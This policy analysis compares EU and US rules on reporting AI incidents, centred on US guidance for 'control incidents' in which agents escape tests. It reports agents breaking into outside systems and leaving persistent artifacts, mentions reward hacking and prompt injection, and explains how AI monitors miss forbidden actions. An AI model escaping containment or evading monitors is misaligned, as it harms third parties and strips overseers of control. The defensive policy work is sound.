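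Henna Virkkunen promised to pursue the proposal despite American resistance, according to the *EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (October 2026). Donald Trump had rejected calls to slow frontier AI development. The German Marshall Fund quotes his post that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and says he considered his leadership and regulatory authority enough protection against the risks. A weaker arrangement, such as sharing incident reports without creating a new body, might be more likely to gain American support.

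### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration asked companies to police themselves. Six developers joined the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that accompanied Trump's September order on the term "Super Intelligence". On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

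The AI industry may respond by setting up a body to regulate itself. One example is FINRA, a private American organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and fines those who break the rules. An AI version could hire people who know how developers run their tests, and could change its rules faster than Congress can change a law. But FINRA can punish its members because brokers generally have to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work. A developer could leave a voluntary AI body if it disliked a ruling, and without government supervision, the companies that paid for the body might write rules that suited themselves.

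In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make federal AI safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

### The workshop of May 2026

The NIST centre had begun working on AI incidents before the summer. The 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to include AI in the standards and methods that incident response teams use. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants.

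NIST already had a guide to incident response, SP 800-61, which it last revised in 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the guide deals with cybersecurity incidents, in which AI can, for example, be the target of an attack or help an attacker write more convincing phishing messages.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident at the workshop. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone attacks the AI system, for instance by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In an "AI-induced incident", the development, misuse or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The examples of malfunction included "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. NIST planned separate guidance for each category.

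An agent that leaves a test by itself belongs mostly in the second category. However, the definition of an incident required harm, so it didn't cover an agent that staff caught before it did any damage. The agencies closed this gap in October.

The industry's main advice was about legal duties. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which leading developers founded, distinguished three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that helps everyone learn. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after something has gone wrong. Incident response is containing and repairing the damage. The FMF warned governments against setting deadlines too short for a thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report would make companies good at responding.

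Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, had a speaker on the panel about responsibility for AI agents. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute also sent a speaker, but NIST lists nobody from the AI Office.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST's centre, by then called CAISSI, published its guidance with the NSA and CISA in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

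The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company or involve hacking. An agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot without permission. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

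"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the agent follows it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as the main cause of a control incident. This helps investigators distinguish a model that pursues a goal in unwanted ways from one that somebody has deceived.

In its press release, the NSA (2026) described the concept more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might not record an escape that its staff stopped before it had such impacts, although companies can learn from these cases without suffering harm.

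### The ten key practices

The agencies arranged ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. A developer might, for example, want to know whether its newest agent can break into a practice network of 20 machines.

Practice 1 is to design and implement technical controls. The developer gives the agent only the access it needs and tells it clearly which machines it may attack. The developer runs the test on temporary machines and deletes them afterwards. If the agent needs the internet, staff make a short list of permitted addresses and send all its traffic through a monitored gateway. They also look for ways the agent could leave behind something that outlasts the test, such as a copy of the model or notes for another agent. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

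The developer then attacks its own controls before the real test. The agencies recommend using both people and AI systems for these attacks, but AI systems only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, since an attack by an AI system might itself cause an escape.

Practice 2 is to build organisational and personnel readiness. The company decides in advance what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, holds drills, and sets up a channel through which outsiders can report that one of its agents is attacking them. The agencies also recommend partnerships with independent auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics complain OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the developers do not hire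 established security firms. Those firms know more about intruders, but the research organisations probably know more about how models behave, so a developer might need both.

Detection begins with practice 3, monitoring for unexpected activity. Security teams should examine the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the wider network. In the example, a connection to a 21st machine should trigger a network alarm even if the agent's written reasoning looks harmless.

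Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because people cannot read so much data. A simple calculation explains the difficulty. Suppose the agent takes a million actions, ten of them forbidden, and an AI monitor catches 99% of forbidden actions but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

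- forbidden actions flagged: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- harmless actions flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Staff would have to check about 1,010 alarms to find ten real problems, which is feasible, unlike reading all million actions. But this assumes the monitor catches 99% of forbidden actions, which the developer can only verify by planting some and counting how many it catches. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. If the monitor and the agent run on similar models, they may share blind spots.

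Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence if the agent leaves its test environment. This can conflict with the advice to use temporary machines, because deleting a machine also deletes its records. The developer therefore needs to copy the logs during the test to a place the agent cannot reach.

Practice 6 is to mitigate the undesired activity and shut it down. The agencies want companies to have policies, set in advance, for when to take a model or a test offline. Without such a policy, an engineer may hesitate to stop an expensive test over one strange connection. Stopping the agent may not be enough, because it could have left a program running on someone else's server.

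In the recovery stage, practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives, after hearing about the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Their involvement makes it harder for a company to blame a junior employee later, but executives also feel the most pressure to release a product on time.

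The last three practices are about telling other people. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties. The owner of a hacked server needs to know which accounts the agent used, what it copied and whether it left anything behind, and the developer's logs may be the best record of this. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Because the guidance is voluntary, victims cannot use it to force a developer to hand over its logs or pay for repairs.

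Practice 9 is to notify the government, and practice 10 is to share information publicly. This order makes sense because describing an unfixed flaw publicly could help attackers. A developer could first warn the victim and the authorities, then publish the details once the victim has fixed its systems.

The agencies left some work for later, including a common way to score the severity of incidents. Until they finish it, one company may rate an incident as minor that another would rate as serious. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61 and to work on how organisations share incident information, according to its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

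### Who must report what

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm and start when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
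| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

US federal law has no equivalent for AI developers. The closest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, which mainly puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an attack. According to the National Law Review, the proposed rules would require a covered organisation to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, even if the cause was still unknown. Ransom payments would have to be reported within 24 hours. Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that the final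 rules were still not in force in September 2026 and that key details were uncertain.

California's SB 53 puts a duty on developers, but only for "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Most break-ins to a company's server would not qualify.

| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 2 to 15 days for signatories | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
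| US key practices | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Affected parties, government and public | None that binds | None |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Critical infrastructure organisations | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Subpoena, then a civil lawsuit |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

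Suppose a developer that has signed the Code learns on 1 March that its agent has broken into a German electricity company and stolen customer data. The developer has until 6 March to tell the AI Office, or until 3 March if the agent also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the power supply. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, the electricity company must also send an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. If the electricity company were in Ohio, CIRCIA's proposed rules would probably give it 72 hours to report, but the developer would have no federal deadline.

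The EU and the US also count different events:

| Event | Control incident under the US guidance? | Reportable under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into another company by itself during a test | Yes | Yes, if the breach is serious and the research exemption does not apply |
| Gateway stops an agent that was about to get out | No, a near-miss | Not by itself |
| Agent contacts an outsider without permission but does no harm | Yes, if the action is significant | Probably not |
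| Agent obeys an attacker's hidden instruction and disables a water plant | Probably not | Yes, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |

The European rules depend mainly on harm, while the American definition depends on whether the operator lost control. The American approach is better for learning because it includes failures that did no damage this time, but the European one gives a regulator fewer, more important cases.

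Both depend on the developer noticing an escape, so a five-day deadline achieves little if staff first read the logs six weeks after the test. Johnson reports that Anthropic discovered its July incidents only later, and that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

### Legal duties or voluntary guidance

Europe's best argument against voluntary reporting is that companies have reasons not to disclose incidents. A report can embarrass a developer, invite lawsuits and help its competitors. In September, Reuters reported a previously undisclosed case in which OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. If reporting is voluntary, the public will mostly hear about incidents from the most honest companies, which may then look more dangerous than those that hide them.

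One objection to a reporting duty is that it can produce paperwork instead of safety, because a company that fears a fine may report only what the law demands. The AI Office also has few people to read the reports it receives. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a mandate does not create the ability to respond, but governments can require reports and improve that ability at the same time.

The main advantages of the American approach are speed and technical detail. The agencies published specific advice about three months after the July incidents, while the Commission was still asking questions, and they can revise it without changing a law. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who argue that established security measures can largely control the risk. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says developers already have a strong incentive to be careful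 because they face significant liability if their models cause harm, according to The News International.

The incidents are the best evidence against relying on voluntary advice. Long before 2026, NIST had published advice on restricting a program's access and monitoring its network traffic. According to cybersecurity experts, the developers' test environments in the summer of 2026 still lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. These companies employ some of the world's best engineers, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main explanation. They were probably in a hurry, and another voluntary document would not remove that pressure.

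The EU's duties did not prevent the incidents either, as defenders of the American approach can point out. But the Commission could not enforce those duties until August, so the summer's events are weak evidence of whether they work.

### Where the two sides could share reports

Governments collect incident reports for different purposes, and Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers who want to harmonise reporting rules should tie them to those purposes. Reports of agent escapes have at least three purposes, each requiring different information: warning other potential victims, learning from mistakes and punishing negligence.

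Warnings are the easiest information to share. If an agent exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software, a hospital in Lyon needs a description of the flaw and the signs of an intrusion, but not the developer's name. The cybersecurity agencies ENISA and CISA have had a working arrangement for exchanging information since December 2023, so they would not need a new treaty to pass on such warnings. They could do so within hours, well before the AI Office received a full report.

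The AI Office and the NIST centre could learn from incidents and near-misses by exchanging anonymous summaries of them. A summary might record how long the agent had run, which control failed, how staff noticed and how long they took to stop it. If most escapes in 40 such summaries began with a misconfigured gateway, both bodies would know what to test first. They would need common definitions, and probably a common severity score, which the American agencies have not yet written. The AI Office could comment on that work while it is still in progress.

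Full reports on named companies are much harder to share because, as with test results, the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply and developers fear European fines. The FMF warned about a similar problem when it asked governments to ensure that sharing information doesn't accidentally trigger reporting duties.

A developer could send the same factual account to the EU's AI Office and the NIST centre, covering the timeline, the model version, the agent's permissions, the cause and the repairs. The developer could attach the legal statements that the AI Office needs and give the NIST centre extra technical details under its existing agreement. This would save the developer work and let officials on both sides discuss the same facts without sharing their files. The arrangement would still depend on the developer's consent, at least for the American copy.

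Neither side has announced a joint project to share incident reports.
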